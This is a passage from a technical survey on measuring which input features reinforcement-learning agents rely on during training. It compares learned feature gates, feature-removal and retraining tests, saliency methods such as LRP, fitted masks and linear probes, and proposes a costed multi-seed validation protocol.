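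The effect of the starting values fades as e^(−2λt), where λ is the strength of the penalty and t is the step size times the number of steps. With λ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.01, the effect takes 50,000 steps to fall to 37 per cent of its initial size, so the early part of a curve still depends on the starting values. Kolb and colleagues confirmed the exponential decay in a small image classifier. In deeper networks, a researcher should penalise the later weights too, as Zou and Tian do.

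LassoNet, by Lemhadri and colleagues, gives each feature a direct connection to the output with coefficient θᵢ, penalises the size of θᵢ, and limits the magnitude of each first-layer weight for that feature to M·|θᵢ|. The network then cannot make up for a small coefficient with large first-layer weights. A direct connection helps little with a feature that matters only in combination with others, so M has to be large enough for the network to use that feature even when θᵢ is small.

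Another approach is to add features known to be irrelevant and compare every other feature with them. Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 noise features to the 13 real ones in a data set of house prices. LassoNet's error was lowest when it kept 13 features, of which 12 were real.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that preserves its correlations with the other features but provides no extra information about the answer. *DeepPINK* (2018) gives each feature and its knockoff equal starting weights, and training determines which gets more weight. Zou and Tian average the first-layer weight norms of each feature and its knockoff over many penalty settings, then subtract the knockoff's average from the real feature's. Knockoffs can guarantee a limit on the expected share of false selections, but Zou and Tian's setting assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution. An agent's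 observations depend on one another, and their distribution changes with the policy, so the guarantee does not carry over.

Planted distractors still provide a useful reference level for an agent's gates. A researcher could copy several features from other episodes, which preserves their units and their pattern over time but breaks their connection to the current state. If training lowers all gates together, it lowers the planted ones too. With 19 planted distractors that behave like the real ones, a useless feature has a 1 in 20 chance of ending with a larger gate than all of them, so we would expect about three of 60 useless features to do so by chance. The planted features also make the task harder, so the resulting agent may differ somewhat from the one the researcher set out to study.

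Changing the gate itself can also help. *GRAFT* (2026), which predicts the time until an event such as a patient's death, compares plain sigmoid gates with gates that vary randomly during training. The two did about equally well on the original data. When the researchers added five or ten noise features for every real one, performance got much worse with the sigmoid gates. It dropped less with the random gates, but they make individual curves noisier.

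Plotting one curve per seed solves the averaging problem. If the curves jump at different times, aligning them at the jump before averaging preserves the jump's shape. Plotting the average return and each feature's standard deviation on the same time axis also helps show whether a gate moved when the agent's data changed.

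## Checking gates by removing the feature

The product of a gate and the weights behind it is still computed only from the network's parameters. A removal test involves taking the feature away from the agent and recording what changes. Rescaling the gate and weights to offset each other doesn't affect the result, because the agent's behaviour stays the same.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods differ in three choices: how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they record, and how they summarise the results. For an agent, the recorded behaviour is usually its actions or its return.

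### Four ways to remove a feature

The simplest way to remove a feature is to hold it at its average. Suppose the thermostat agent heats whenever thermometer A reads below 20, and A's average over the winter was 20.1. With A held at 20.1, the heater never runs and the room goes cold. If the average had been 19.9, the heater would never have stopped. The return falls in both cases, but how far it falls depends on which side of the threshold the average lies. Beechey and colleagues similarly point out that an agent will treat a fixed placeholder as an ordinary reading unless training has taught it that the value means "unknown".

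A researcher can also set the gate to 0 by hand and leave every other parameter unchanged. This is the same as holding the feature at its average if the readings average zero, but with raw readings the network receives a room temperature of 0 °C. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes an equivalent operation on a sepsis treatment policy, in which every connection leaving one input is cut. A model checker can then compute how far the patients' probability of survival falls. Closing a gate by hand is especially useful for checking low gates, because even closing a gate of 0.05 may still change the agent's actions if the weights applied after it are large.

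Shuffling across time replaces each reading with one from another moment. The thermostat's heater then runs about as often as before but at the wrong times, so the loss is probably smaller than with a stuck reading. Shuffling every step separately makes a smoothly changing temperature jumpy, which could disrupt an agent that has memory or compares successive readings. Replaying the feature's whole record from another episode avoids these jumps.

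Finally, a researcher can train a new agent without the feature.

| Removal | Change in actions on recorded observations | Change in return over new episodes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at the mean | policy use | return dependence | the result depends on one constant |
| Close the gate by hand | policy use | return dependence | zero may be an impossible reading |
| Shuffle across time | policy use | return dependence | features appear in combinations that never occur |
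| Retrain without it | not applicable | task need | the new agent can use a substitute |

None of these tests measures encoding. *BXRL* (2026) suggests recording any chosen measure of behaviour instead of the return. For the thermostat, the share of heating done by the left heater on bright days would show the dependence on brightness that does not appear in the return.

### Inputs the agent has never met

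In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) tested shuffling on data generated from their own formula. Five of the ten features had the same coefficient, so they should have ranked equally. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, shuffling ranked that pair above the other three in neural networks and random forests, and often above a feature whose coefficient was 20 per cent larger. The ranking stayed correct for linear models. Shuffling one of the pair creates combinations of values that were rare in the training data. In a simpler problem, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on similar data, and the networks' predictions varied much more on such combinations than on common ones.

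Retraining without a feature avoids unfamiliar inputs but assigns less importance to correlated features. Suppose a linear model adds two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9. By Hooker and Mentch's formulas, shuffling one of them raises the average squared error by 2. Retraining without it raises the error by only 0.19, because the other feature contains most of the same information. Retraining without both raises it by 3.8. Since testing either feature alone would not show this larger increase, Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features together.

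Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a shuffle that stays close to real data. They first map the values onto a bell curve, which keeps the replacements within each feature's normal range. They then predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. If two thermometers, A and B, are identical, B predicts A perfectly and leaves nothing to shuffle, so an agent that reads only A would appear not to use it. That is the right result for Borgonovo and colleagues, who want to measure the information that no other feature carries. To check a gate, a researcher needs to know which reading the network uses, and ordinary shuffling comes closer to showing that. Running both is useful because, if only the ordinary shuffle has a large effect, either the feature has a substitute or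 the shuffle has given the agent unfamiliar observations.

Unfamiliar inputs can have a very large effect. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of each photograph's pixels with a constant, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. Classifiers retrained on the altered photographs reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs had survived.

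But the retrained classifier is a different network, and in reinforcement learning the difference can be greater. Beechey and colleagues point out that training on fewer features is a new learning problem, which may fail to converge because the agent sees only part of the state. The new policy may also differ greatly from the original if the original was poor, which is a particular concern for early checkpoints. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that retraining scores partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of how good the tested importance scores are.

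Retraining can still be useful for groups of features. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, trained a simulated four-legged robot on 64 readings in nine groups. Four groups accounted for about 80 per cent of the total importance measured by saliency: joint positions, the direction of gravity, the body's linear velocity and its angular velocity. Agents trained from scratch on those four groups performed about as well as agents trained on all nine. When key groups were missing, performance or the rate of successful learning dropped significantly. These results supported the division into important and unimportant groups but did not test the order of the readings within each group.

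### Gates against retraining in simulated EEG

Deshmukh and colleagues made the most direct comparison between gates and feature removal. Their network receives a simulated EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) and estimates four physiological settings of the simulator, such as how strongly groups of neurons are connected. It does not control anything. Seven statistics summarise the signal at each of five electrodes.

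A small gating network takes all seven statistics and computes a weight for each. One version uses separate sigmoids, and the other uses a softmax, which forces the weights to add up to 1. Deshmukh and colleagues trained each version with nine seeds, along with an ungated network. They then retrained without each statistic in turn, also with nine seeds, and measured the drop in R², an accuracy score that is 1 for perfect estimates. Their gate score is the weight multiplied by the absolute value of the standardised statistic, averaged over examples.

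| Feature | Drop in R² after retraining without it | Sigmoid score (rank) | Softmax score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 (7) | 0.094 (6) |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 (6) | 0.087 (7) |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 (4) | 0.123 (5) |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 (3) | 0.124 (4) |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 (1) | 0.126 (2) |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 (2) | 0.132 (1) |
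| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 (5) | 0.124 (3) |

The rank correlation between the drop in R² and the gate score averaged −0.61 for sigmoid gates and −0.56 for softmax gates. Total signal power, by far the most needed feature, had the lowest score with one kind of gate and the second lowest with the other. Leaving that feature out still gave a correlation of −0.41 for both kinds. The scores from the two kinds of gate were fairly well correlated with each other (0.64), so they were consistent but did not reflect how much the task needed each feature. Poor accuracy cannot explain the result, because R² was 0.791 without gates, 0.792 with sigmoid gates and 0.761 with softmax gates.

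Part of the disagreement arises because the score multiplies each gate by the feature's average size. Standardised features all have the same standard deviation, but their average sizes can differ. A bell-shaped feature has an average size of about 0.8, while a feature that takes one value 99 per cent of the time and another value otherwise has an average size of about 0.2. Multiplying by size therefore lowers the score of features that are usually close to their mean. With the raw gates alone, the correlations weakened to −0.30 and −0.21 but stayed negative.

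Part of the disagreement may also come from comparing the gates with what the task needs. Hjorth mobility and dominant frequency both describe how fast the signal oscillates. A network could use both heavily, while a new network could still do well with only one of them. High gates on both features would then fairly describe what the trained network uses.

The gate's low score for total signal power is still misleading. The other six statistics are poor substitutes for it because they don't change when the whole signal becomes stronger. Networks trained without total signal power lost 0.21 in R², whereas the sigmoid-gated network lost nothing, so the gated network must have used it despite giving it the lowest score.

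Deshmukh and colleagues do not establish what the gates were tracking. Larger weights after the gate on total signal power could have made up for its low value. The gate values also depended on the observation, including total signal power, so the gating network could have passed on information about power through the other six gates.

That leak cannot happen with the fixed gates that Senapati and Hanna gave their agents, but the weights can still compensate. An agent's gates also train on data that change with its behaviour, whereas the EEG network's gates did not. The EEG result is therefore a good reason to distrust an unchecked gate in an agent, but it does not show that fixed gates would also rank features backwards.

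The two studies do not conflict, because Senapati and Hanna checked only whether gates separate useful features from planted distractors, whereas nearly all of the EEG statistics are useful. Repeating the EEG experiment with fixed gates and using the product of gate and weights as the score would show how much of the problem remains.

### The dispute over attention weights

Language researchers had already argued over a similar question. An attention layer computes a weight for each word in a text, with the weights adding up to 1, and many researchers took a large weight to mean that the word mattered. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed this in "Attention is not Explanation" (2019). *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) recounts that Jain and Wallace found attention weights did not necessarily correlate strongly with importance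 scores based on gradients. They also often found very different weights that left a model's predictions almost unchanged.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had treated each attention weight as independent of the parameters that compute it. Jain and Wallace's search could therefore find weights that the model could not have learned. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the demand that an explanation be the only possible one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarises this argument as treating attention as "an" explanation and not "the" explanation.

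The reply does not settle how accurate that explanation is, and removal tests have given mixed results. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test by Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith, who removed words and recorded how soon the model's decision changed. Multiplying attention by its gradient ranked the words better than attention alone. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments that removed whole attention heads, which each compute their own set of weights. The heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists a correction that accounts for the size of the vector each weight multiplies, much as a researcher can multiply a gate by the weights behind it. It also cites researchers who question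 the need for attention as an explanation when saliency methods already exist.

The latest results are more favourable. *CVTA* (2026) tests a model that predicts irregularly timed measurements from medical data. Setting the attention on the three most attended variables to zero, and rescaling the rest to add up to 1, raised the mean squared error by 0.0417. Doing the same to the least attended variables had almost no effect. But this second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because setting a weight to zero usually changes little when it is already near zero. The comparison also doesn't test the order of the variables between the top and bottom.

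*CAMAL* (2026) describes image models whose attention was trained to match outlines of the relevant object. Removing the most attended pixels reduced these models' confidence faster than it did for models trained in the ordinary way. Attention can therefore become a better guide to which inputs a model relies on when it is trained to focus on the relevant ones. An engineer trying to discover which features an agent uses has no equivalent of these outlines to train with.

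Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection about detached weights is a stronger defence of conditional masks than of fixed gates. A fixed gate is a free-standing parameter, and rescaling can always change its value without changing the agent's behaviour. Such a gate can still be "an" explanation in their sense, but only if it passes a removal test. A quick test, suggested by Jain and Wallace's search, is to swap the gate values of two standardised features, leave all the weights alone, and see whether the agent's actions change. If they hardly change, the difference between the two gates means little.

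### A protocol for an agent with 20 features

The following protocol tests whether each feature's gate curve tracks how much the agent relies on that feature during training. It assumes fixed gates on the actor, features standardised with a constant mean and standard deviation, and runs of one million steps, the length Senapati and Hanna used for SAC.

1. Train six agents that differ only in their random seed. Save checkpoints after 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of training, and log each gate and the size of the weights behind it.
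2. Run every checkpoint for 20 episodes and record the observations. Measure each feature's policy use by shuffling its readings within that checkpoint's recordings.
3. Run every checkpoint for another 20 episodes with each feature replayed from a different episode, and 20 more with each gate closed by hand. The fall in return gives two estimates of return dependence. Where they disagree, inspect the agent's behaviour for signs of unfamiliar inputs.
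4. Train new agents without each feature, holding it at a constant zero so that the network keeps its size. Use the same six seeds. Do the same for groups of strongly correlated features, assumed here to number three.
5. For each seed and checkpoint, compute the rank correlation of policy use, return dependence and task need with the gate, and then with the product of gate and weights.

The test that Deshmukh and colleagues used needs at least six seeds to reach the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. It compares the average correlation with the averages that result from flipping the signs of the seeds' correlations in every possible way. With five seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six, it is 2/64, or about 0.03. Six seeds are still too few to test five checkpoints separately after correcting for multiple tests, so the researcher should choose one checkpoint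 for the main test in advance.

Agreement at one checkpoint does not validate the shape of a curve, so the researcher should also compare the change in each gate between neighbouring checkpoints with the change in its feature's policy use. Return dependence is less helpful early in training, because an agent that performs badly has little return to lose. Measuring task need does not require separate retraining for each checkpoint, because the researcher can compare the learning curves with and without a feature at the same number of steps.

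| Part of the protocol | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original agents | 6 seeds | 6 training runs |
| Retraining without single features | 20 × 6 | 120 training runs |
| Retraining without correlated groups | 3 × 6 | 18 training runs |
| Tests on checkpoints | 41 conditions × 5 checkpoints × 6 seeds × 20 episodes | 24,600 episodes |

The total is 144 training runs, or 144 million steps. At three million steps per run, the length used for the PPO agents, it would be 432 million. At 1,000 steps per episode, the tests on checkpoints add 24.6 million steps, which take less compute because the agent does not learn during them. Retraining without each possible pair of features, instead of without three chosen groups, would alone take 1,140 runs. A researcher who only wants to know which features the trained networks use can skip the retraining and needs only the six original runs.

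## Saliency measured at successive checkpoints

A researcher can apply a saliency method to every saved checkpoint of an agent, with or without gates, without retraining it or running new episodes. Plotting the scores against training time gives one curve per feature. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* gives an early example, with saliency maps of the same game frames for agents saved ten million training frames apart. In Space Invaders, saliency for the half-trained agents was on the shield in front of their ship. Later agents had learned to aim, and their saliency followed the enemies.

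### Three ways to compute saliency

The simplest method takes the gradient of an output y with respect to a feature:

saliency of i = |∂y/∂xᵢ|.

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) averaged this score over many observations for an agent that runs industrial air compressors. The agent's features are named sensor readings and demand forecasts. The system's pressure and the forecasts dominated its decisions, while readings from individual compressors mattered less.

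Perturbation methods change the feature and compare the outputs before and after:

saliency of i = ½‖y(x) − y(x with feature i changed)‖².

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* perturbs images by blurring a small region instead of changing one feature. Policy use is this kind of perturbation score, averaged over recorded observations.

Gradients and perturbations can give different measures of saliency. Suppose the thermostat heats with probability σ(2(20 − A)), where A is thermometer A's reading. The slope's magnitude is 0.5 at 20 degrees but only about 0.005 at 17 degrees, even though replacing 17 with 23 would cut the probability from 0.998 to 0.002. The gradient at 17 is small because heating is already almost certain, so a tiny change in temperature barely changes the probability. Taking the gradient of the quantity inside the sigmoid, 2(20 − A), avoids this problem because its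 slope is −2 everywhere.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the output and divides it among the units that produced it. It then divides each unit's share among the units one layer down, and continues until it reaches the features:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and qᵢⱼ measures how much unit i contributed to it. Suppose an output of 4 is the sum of +6 from thermometer A and −2 from brightness. If q is the contribution itself, A receives 6 and brightness receives −2. A popular variant, the α1β0 rule, counts only positive contributions, so A receives all 4 and brightness receives nothing, even though it lowered the output.

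### Saliency in a gated linear policy

Consider a policy with two gated features:

a = w₁g₁x₁ + w₂g₂x₂.

The gradient with respect to xᵢ is gᵢwᵢ, the gate times the weight. If thermometer A has a gate of 0.9 and a weight of 1, its saliency is 0.9. Halving the gate and doubling the weight leaves the saliency at 0.45 × 2 = 0.9. The other two methods also give the same results in both cases. Changing A's centred reading from −3 to 3 moves the output by 5.4, and LRP with plain contributions assigns A a relevance of −2.7.

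This works only if the researcher differentiates with respect to the raw reading. The gradient with respect to the gated reading is the weight alone, which doubles. Some LRP rules cause a similar problem. The ω² rule divides relevance in proportion to squared weights and ignores the readings. If two features have gates of 0.5 and 0.25 and weights of 2 and 4, the product of gate and weight is 1 for both, but the rule gives them 20 and 80 per cent of the relevance. Multiplying each weight by its gate before applying the rule gives them equal shares.

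Saliency still depends on a feature's units, so the researcher should multiply it by the feature's standard deviation, as with the product of gate and weights. Saliency provides no information beyond that product in a linear policy, but in a deep network it also reflects the later layers, which the product leaves out.

### The attention profile

Beylier and colleagues used LRP to produce what they call attention profiles, although their agents have no attention layers. They first compute the relevance Rₖ of each unit in the last hidden layer and keep the set S of top units that account for 90 per cent of the total. They then trace each unit's activity back to the input and add up the relevance of all pixels that belong to the same object. The profile value of object j is

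h(j) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾(x),

where the inner sum runs over the units in S, Rⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the part of unit k's activity that LRP traces to object j, and N is the number of observations. A unit with a relevance of 3 that draws 0.8 of its activity from the ball adds 2.4 to the ball's score. When the observation is a list of numbers, an object can be a single feature.

Beylier and colleagues used the same 50 observations at every checkpoint, drawn from games played by 10 untrained and 10 trained A2C agents. Each observation showed every object, with no overlaps. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the profile must come from the network's weights. They also repeated the Breakout analysis with fresh observations at each checkpoint. The overall pattern was the same, but the shares of the ball and bricks differed at some points for DQN and QR-DQN, the two algorithms that estimate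 the value of each action.

### Four algorithms on Atari games

In Breakout, recolouring the bricks severely impaired both the DQN and QR-DQN agents, and the saliency curves suggested a cause. DQN's saliency on the bricks rose early, while its score levelled off at about 200, half that of the other algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN learn repeatedly from a store of past experience, which A2C and PPO do not have. Beylier and colleagues therefore trained agents with stores of between 100 and one million steps. Larger stores raised the bricks' share of saliency from about 25 to 60 per cent, and DQN agents with smaller stores performed better when the bricks were recoloured. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the store probably explains only part of the difference.

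The researchers compared final profiles in four games, with 10 agents per algorithm. They measured how well the groups separated on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (perfect separation), and the results ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. The p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest possible with the 99 random regroupings they used. They ran a recolouring test only in Breakout, so it is less clear what the differences in the other games mean for behaviour.

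### Changing the reward in Pong

To isolate the effect of rewards, Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong. The first had the usual single ball. The second added a ball that had no effect on the reward, and the third rewarded the agent for hitting that extra ball and penalised it for missing. In all three, saliency moved from the displayed scores to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agent's own paddle, a shift that coincided with better play.

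At the end of training, saliency was higher on the original ball when hitting the extra ball earned no reward, and higher on the extra ball when hitting it earned a reward. Twenty agents from each version then had 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. They mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference.

Agents trained with the worthless ball still had some saliency on it and sometimes chased it, which Beylier and colleagues interpret as misallocated attention. But the worthless ball may have been informative. Both balls start in the centre and move in the same horizontal direction but opposite vertical directions, so until one reaches a paddle, the height of each can be worked out from the height of the other. An agent could have used the worthless ball to help track the valuable one, although this would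 not explain why agents sometimes chased the worthless ball.

### Vision and body sense in a simulated arm

The third case study used PPO agents that controlled an arm with 26 simulated muscles. The agents received camera images and body-sense features such as joint angles, velocities and forces. In one task, the arm used a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. The saliency of body-sense features rose while the agents learned to reach the joystick, and the saliency of visual features rose once the reward depended on parking. Among the body-sense features, saliency shifted from accelerations to velocities.

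In the other task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. Saliency was higher for body sense than for vision, perhaps because the agents could memorise where the buttons were. Beylier and colleagues trained 10 new agents with buttons that shifted position at random and compared them with 10 trained on fixed buttons. After 50 million steps, saliency on the buttons was significantly higher in the agents trained with moving buttons (p = 0.009).

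But the agents with moving buttons had barely learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average against 76.4 for the others. The difference in saliency could therefore partly reflect the difference in skill. Gradient saliency differed in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive. A more direct test of memorisation would be to move the buttons for the agents trained on fixed ones and count how often they miss.

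The height of a saliency curve also depends on the method. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in Pong, the ball's share of saliency was higher even before training. In the custom Pong games, LRP assigned most of its relevance to the objects, whereas the gradient and perturbation methods assigned more than 60 per cent to the background. However, every method showed DQN and QR-DQN favouring the bricks in Breakout. Differences between agents on the same observations are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

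### Untested explanations

Beylier and colleagues paired their curves with behavioural tests partly in response to *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, in which Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed how researchers had used saliency in reinforcement learning. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what an agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

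Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations using games whose state they could edit. Researchers had often said that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels through the wall, and one agent had high saliency around a tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency around the tunnel became weaker or stronger depending on where the tunnel was. An agent with a general idea of a tunnel should have shown a similar saliency pattern at every position.

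In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Different edits to the score lowered the agent's rewards by different amounts but barely changed the saliency. The correlations between the changes in reward and in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. In the third test, measurements over 1,000 frames and experiments that moved the enemies showed almost no relationship between enemies' saliency and their distance from the player, although enemies had seemed more salient when they were close.

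The Amidar score result partly supports saliency, because the maps highlighted a display that the agent depended on. But the maps could not show how the agent used the score or how much a particular change to it would hurt the agent's performance. A list of named features avoids some of the difficulty with the tunnel, since nobody has to guess which object a joint angle represents. Saliency on that angle would still not show that the agent uses it to anticipate a fall.

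### Maps that barely depend on the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a more basic objection. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer, and recomputed the maps. A map that stays the same cannot describe what the network learned. Gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, did not. Maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input still showed the outline of a bird, but the signed ranking of their pixels soon bore no relation to the original.

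Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same weakness in the LRP rules that Beylier and colleagues later used, including α1β0. Because this rule passes back only positive shares, each layer mixes the relevance further. Suppose each layer has two units, and LRP sends 70 per cent of the first unit's relevance and 40 per cent of the second's to the first unit below. After two layers, the first unit holds 61 per cent of the relevance that started at the first output and 52 per cent of the relevance that started at the second. After three layers, the shares are about 58 and 56 per cent. Eventually the map is nearly the same whichever output the researcher chooses to explain. In one deep classifier, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

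The Atari networks in Beylier and colleagues' study had only five layers, so the mixing was probably milder. But their checks with other methods do not fully answer the objection. The gradient and perturbation versions measured effects on the last hidden layer, ignoring the weights that turn its output into actions. In A2C and PPO, the critic also uses that layer, so a feature that matters only to the critic could score highly. The recolouring and ball-choice experiments are better evidence because they measured behaviour directly.

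Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the choice of images can make a sound method fail the randomisation test. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so even an untrained network's map may highlight it. They built tasks in which the trained and untrained networks' maps ought to differ, such as pairs of photographs where only one determines the answer. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. Both methods they tried passed this version of the test, so they consider the randomisation test too weak to choose between methods and do not conclude that Guided Backpropagation is reliable.

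*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers another partial defence, arguing that methods of this family can be insensitive to randomised weights and still find regions whose removal matters to the network.

Perturbation methods can have this weakness too. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the randomisation test on DQN agents in four games. Maps made by blurring depended relatively little on the output layer. One possible reason is that the saliency formula adds up the squared changes in all the outputs. A DQN agent estimates the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If blurring lowers two estimates from 5 and 4 to 2 and 1, the saliency is ½(3² + 3²) = 9, although the agent still picks the first action. Huber and colleagues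 therefore assess separately how well a map identifies what matters for the overall value and what matters for the advantage of the chosen action.

### Masks fitted to a finished agent

A researcher can also freeze a trained agent and train only a mask in front of it. The result resembles a gate in form but, like saliency, describes an existing agent. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, use a network that computes a mask value m between 0 and 1 for each pixel of an observation s. It learns from 50,000 recorded observations by minimising

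½‖π(m ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α‖m‖₁,

where π is the frozen policy and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. The first term keeps the agent's actions the same, and the second penalises the total size of the mask.

Frozen weights cannot grow to compensate for a small mask value, so rescaling is no longer a problem. We can check this in the linear policy by fitting one mask value per feature. If the features are standardised and independent, and cᵢ = gᵢwᵢ is the combined weight, the best mask value is

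mᵢ = 1 − α/cᵢ², or 0 if this is negative.

With a penalty of α = 0.01, combined weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 give mask values of 0.99, 0.89 and 0. With α = 0.05, they give 0.95, 0.44 and 0. The mask values depend on the penalty but not on how training divided each combined weight between the gate and the weight. Shi and colleagues raise the penalty gradually to see which parts of an image the mask keeps longest. In the Duckietown driving simulator, it kept nearby lane markings longer than distant ones.

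Shi and colleagues also trained new agents that could see only the pixels each method left visible. In the racing game Enduro, the average return was 2,755 with the fitted masks, 1,741 with perturbation maps and 820 with gradient maps. The fitted masks therefore kept more of the information needed for the task, but because the agents were new, this does not show which pixels the original agent used. Multiplicative masks also have no effect on black objects, whose pixels are already zero, so the researchers had to add a small value to every pixel to apply the method to a tennis game.

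Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, fit the mask by matching rewards instead of actions. The environment provides no gradient from the reward to the action, so they train the mask by reinforcement learning. In Duckietown, matching actions highlighted both white edge lines and the yellow centre line, whereas matching rewards usually highlighted only the right edge. Removing the yellow line left the agent's return almost unchanged, but removing the right edge sharply reduced it.

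The agent's exact steering seemed to depend on the yellow line, which Yang and colleagues call redundant attention. Removing the line made it harder for the masked agent to reproduce the original actions, and adding extra yellow lines made it easier. Matching actions measures something close to policy use, while matching rewards measures something close to return dependence. For the thermostat that chooses its heater by the light, matching actions would keep both thermometer A and brightness, while matching rewards would keep only thermometer A.

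### Gates and saliency compared

| | Fixed gate | Gradient or perturbation saliency | Mask fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | one parameter per feature | extra calculations at each checkpoint | extra training at each checkpoint |
| Scope | one value for all observations | one value per observation, which can be averaged | one value for all observations or one for each |
| Effect on the agent | changes how it learns | none | none |
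| Two identical features | split depends on starting weights and optimiser | shows how this agent's output responds to each | may keep only one if either is enough |

Gradient saliency and perturbation differ little in computation when the observation is a list of features. With 20 features and 50 observations, gradient saliency for one output takes 50 backward passes through the network, and perturbing each feature once takes 1,000 extra forward passes. Perturbing images takes more computation, since blurring an 80-by-80 image at every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 forward passes per frame, or 12,800 for 50 frames.

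Researchers can choose the observations on which they measure saliency, which they can't do with a fixed gate. This helps with features that matter only in rare situations. The thermostat's wind sensor matters only during storms, which take up one minute in 1,000, so a random set of 50 observations has about a 95 per cent chance of containing no storm. A researcher can add observations from storms to the set.

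Measuring saliency also does not change the agent. A gate curve describes an agent that learned with gates, and Senapati and Hanna's results show that gates can change learning considerably. An engineer who wants to understand an existing ungated agent therefore needs saliency or a fitted mask. If an agent already has gates, plotting gradient saliency alongside them takes little extra work and shows whether a falling gate reduced the feature's influence.

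When features are redundant, saliency can miss dependence that multiplying each gate by its weights would reveal. Suppose an agent turns on a heater whenever either of two thermometers reads below 20, and both read 17. Raising either reading alone to 23 leaves the heater on, so perturbation gives both thermometers a score of zero on this observation, even though both have nonzero weights behind their gates. Raising both readings to 23 turns the heater off, which is another reason to test strongly correlated features as a group.

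## Probes and other measures of what the network holds

A network may compute quantities that are not among its inputs, such as how fast the room is cooling. A probe can find such a quantity, but no input gate corresponds to it.

### Fitting a probe at each checkpoint

To fit a linear probe, a researcher runs a saved agent on a set of observations and records the activations h of one hidden layer, along with the true value of the quantity of interest. The probe's prediction is

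v · h + b,

where v holds one weight per unit and b is a constant. Regression chooses v and b to bring the predictions as close as possible to the true values, while the agent's own weights stay frozen. The researcher then scores the probe on episodes that the regression did not use, because neighbouring moments of one episode are too alike for a fair test. Repeating this at every checkpoint gives a curve. Each checkpoint needs a new probe, since training can move a quantity to different units. As with saliency, the observations should stay the same throughout.

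If the probed quantity is itself an input feature, the probe's score usually starts high. Suppose four features enter a first layer of 64 units with random weights and, for simplicity, no activation function. The layer holds 64 mixtures of four numbers, which is more than enough to solve for all four. A small gate does not prevent this, because the probe's weights can undo the scaling just as the network's can. The gate could therefore rise to 0.95 or fall to 0.05 while the probe's score stays at its maximum. Scores from later layers are more informative, because a deep network can discard features before they reach those layers.

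Gates that replace the removed signal with noise are an exception. For a standardised feature that can't be predicted from the other features, the best linear probe on the gated reading has an R² of g²/(g² + (1 − g)²), where g is the gate's value. This is 0.5 for a gate of 0.5 and about 0.003 for a gate of 0.05.

### The same probe on the raw observation

A high probe score may only mean that the quantity is easy to predict from the raw observation. The usual check is to train a second probe of the same kind on that observation and compare the scores.

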